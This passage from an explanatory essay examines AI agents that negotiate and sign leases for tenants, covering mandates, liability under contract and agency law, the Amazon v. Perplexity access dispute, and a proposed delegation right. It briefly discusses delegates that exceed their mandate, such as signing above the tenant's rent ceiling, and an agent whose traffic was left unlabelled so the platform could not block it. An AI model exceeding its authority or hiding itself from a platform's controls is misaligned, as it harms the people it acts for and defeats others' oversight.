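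The requirement for adequate information also carries over. Roff says that users should understand the outcome they want, the technology and the context. The tenant therefore needs to know what her delegate is trying to achieve, how it tends to fail and what the new lease contains. Because people often approve requests without close attention, she needs some of this information while she is writing the mandate. For example, the provider could warn her then that the delegate tends to accept the first decent offer.

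The third element is traceable responsibility. In DiNapoli's example, a commander sends a drone after a man in a blue hat, and the drone hits a civilian. If several men in the area were wearing blue hats, the fault lies mainly with the people who gave the description. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, the fault may lie with those who built or tested the drone.

The same distinction applies to a lease. If the tenant set her rent limit at $1,900 by mistake and the delegate signed at $1,850, the error is hers. If she set it at $1,600 and the delegate signed at $1,850 after misreading the rent as $1,580, the developer bears more of the responsibility. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to keep a record of her instructions, what the delegate saw and what it did.

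### What does not carry over

The strictest requirements for weapons exist because weapons kill people who never agreed to the risk. The tenant mostly risks her own money and home, and she can accept less control in return for a faster delegate. The default that Amoroso and Tamburrini propose would be too strict for her. She has less freedom to make that choice when other people could be harmed, as when her delegate passes on a flatmate's payslip.

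The argument from dignity applies better to a landlord's use of AI than to a tenant's. If an AI system decides to evict a family and no person considers the case, the family could complain that nobody made the decision. That complaint would hardly apply to a tenant's AI agent negotiating over $20 a month.

The military also gives its operators support that the tenant doesn't have. The US directive requires training, testing under realistic conditions and controls that a trained operator can readily understand. Patriot crews were trained and still made fatal mistakes. The tenant may have had only a two-minute introduction in an app, so her provider has to make up for that through design. Roff asks for systems built for "the practical user" instead of an ideal user in a laboratory, which matters even more for delegates than for weapons.

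A weapon's operator has officers who plan the mission, set the limits and investigate failures. A tenant who delegates to an AI agent has to do all of this herself, and she also bears the loss. No superior will notice if she sets a foolish limit, and no one else will investigate if the agent goes wrong. Contract law and consumer law have to provide much of the accountability that military discipline provides for weapons.

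### Who answers for a lease that nobody read

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law. Its term "electronic agent" covers programs that act or respond without human review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. If the tenant's AI agent accepts an offer of $1,590 from the landlord's AI agent, neither side can escape the lease just because no person read it.

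Section 14 doesn't settle what happens when a delegate exceeds its mandate. Suppose the tenant's ceiling is $1,600 and the delegate signs a lease at $1,650. The official comments on the Act treat an electronic agent as a tool and hold the person who uses it responsible for the results. On that view, the lease probably binds her.

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, gives a principal more protection. A human agent binds her by acting within the authority she gave or appeared to give. She is also bound if she later accepts the deal, for example by paying the new rent. Otherwise the deal generally doesn't bind her, and the other side may be able to sue the agent for claiming authority he lacked. But a program has no money and can't be sued, and the American Law Institute's summary of agency law treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, so it is unclear how much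 of this protection the tenant would get.

If courts do apply the rules on apparent authority, she could protect herself by showing the landlord her delegate's limits. A landlord that had seen a $1,600 ceiling could hardly claim it believed the delegate had authority to agree to $1,650. But the landlord would also know how much she was willing to pay. She could more safely disclose limits with little bargaining value, such as a ban on signing for longer than twelve months.

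Section 10 of the Act also lets an individual undo the effect of an error she makes while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the error promptly, return anything she received and not have benefited from it. This could help a tenant who types the wrong figure into the landlord's website, but it doesn't clearly help one whose own delegate makes the mistake.

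Companies can't easily avoid responsibility for what their AI says either. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements to a passenger. A landlord whose AI staff promise a new boiler should expect a similar ruling.

The position of the company that provides the delegate is less clear. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that published cases of agents exceeding their instructions make this kind of harm foreseeable, so an organisation that deploys an agent can't use its unpredictability as an excuse. This seems right for a company with lawyers and engineers. It would be harsh on a tenant who downloaded an app, and courts will have to decide whether she or the provider counts as the deployer. The paper also notes that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible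 for what it did there.

### Whether the landlord must let the delegate in

The landlord's website may block the tenant's delegate even if she is responsible for it. The leading US case on this is Amazon's suit against Perplexity, filed in November 2025. It concerns Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it wouldn't authorise such tools, and Perplexity had declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

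An earlier decision, in a 2016 case about Facebook, seemed to favour Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the platform revoke a third party's access even though users had shared their passwords with that third party.

On August 4, 2026, the same court lifted the injunction against Perplexity. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports that the court based its decision on how the software works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon, so the court held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. It called the assistant "a tool, not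 a person", according to McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

On September 10, the appeals court again rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity and left its August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). That ruling had sent the rest of the case back to the lower court.

The decision doesn't oblige any platform to admit delegates. The court limited it to the meaning of "access" under these laws, on the facts it had, and said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that a court might rule differently on an agent whose servers contact a website directly. That could exclude many delegates, since most run on their provider's servers. The paper also notes that the data company hiQ won an important ruling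 against LinkedIn on the hacking law, but later accepted a judgment that included $500,000 in damages after a court found it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

The ruling may also expose users to lawsuits. If the user is the one accessing the site, a platform that can't sue the developer might sue her instead. The court worried that Amazon's reading of the hacking law could make ordinary users criminals, but it left open claims under the terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the case alongside McCarthy, fears that people could face legal trouble for visiting a site without first studying its rules, but he also asks why the law shouldn't support a site that has clearly refused agents. The landlord could therefore ban AI agents in its website's terms and hold the tenant to them, unless some other law stopped it.

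*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes a right that would restrict such refusals. An account holder could authorise an automated proxy to do what she may already do by hand, and could cancel that authority at any time. The proxy would act in her name and could never do more than her account allows, so it would have no right of its own to enter the platform.

They use an economic model to compare three rules. Under platform control, the platform can refuse any proxy. Under user control, it must accept whichever proxy the user chooses. Under certified delegation, it must accept any proxy that meets verifiable standards for things such as authorisation, security, record-keeping and how often the proxy contacts the site, but may refuse proxies that don't.

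The three parties in the model are the user, the agent's provider and the platform. Each invests before they bargain over the gains, which they split by the Shapley value. This gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. In an invented example, the user is a tenant, the platform is the landlord's website, and automated renewals are worth $12 a month when all three parties cooperate. If the landlord can block the agent, no smaller group can produce anything, so each party gets $4. If the agent's access has legal protection, and the tenant and the provider can produce $9 by themselves, they get $5.50 each and the landlord gets $1. A provider that expects a veto would therefore spend less on making its agent work with the landlord's website.

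User control has its own drawback. Some of the harm from a careless delegate falls on the platform and its other users instead of the provider, so the provider will invest too little in safety. Certification is meant to correct this while keeping most of the provider's reason to invest. In Zhang and Xu's simulations, certification can waste less of the possible gains than either alternative, but they chose the numbers to illustrate the model and don't present them as estimates of any real dispute.

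They don't claim one rule suits every platform. Protecting delegates is more valuable where the user and the agent create most of the benefit, and a platform's veto is easier to defend where other people's privacy is at stake, as on a social network. A landlord's renewal page seems closer to the first case, since the tenant sees only her own lease. The landlord could still reasonably refuse a delegate that asked for a better offer every second.
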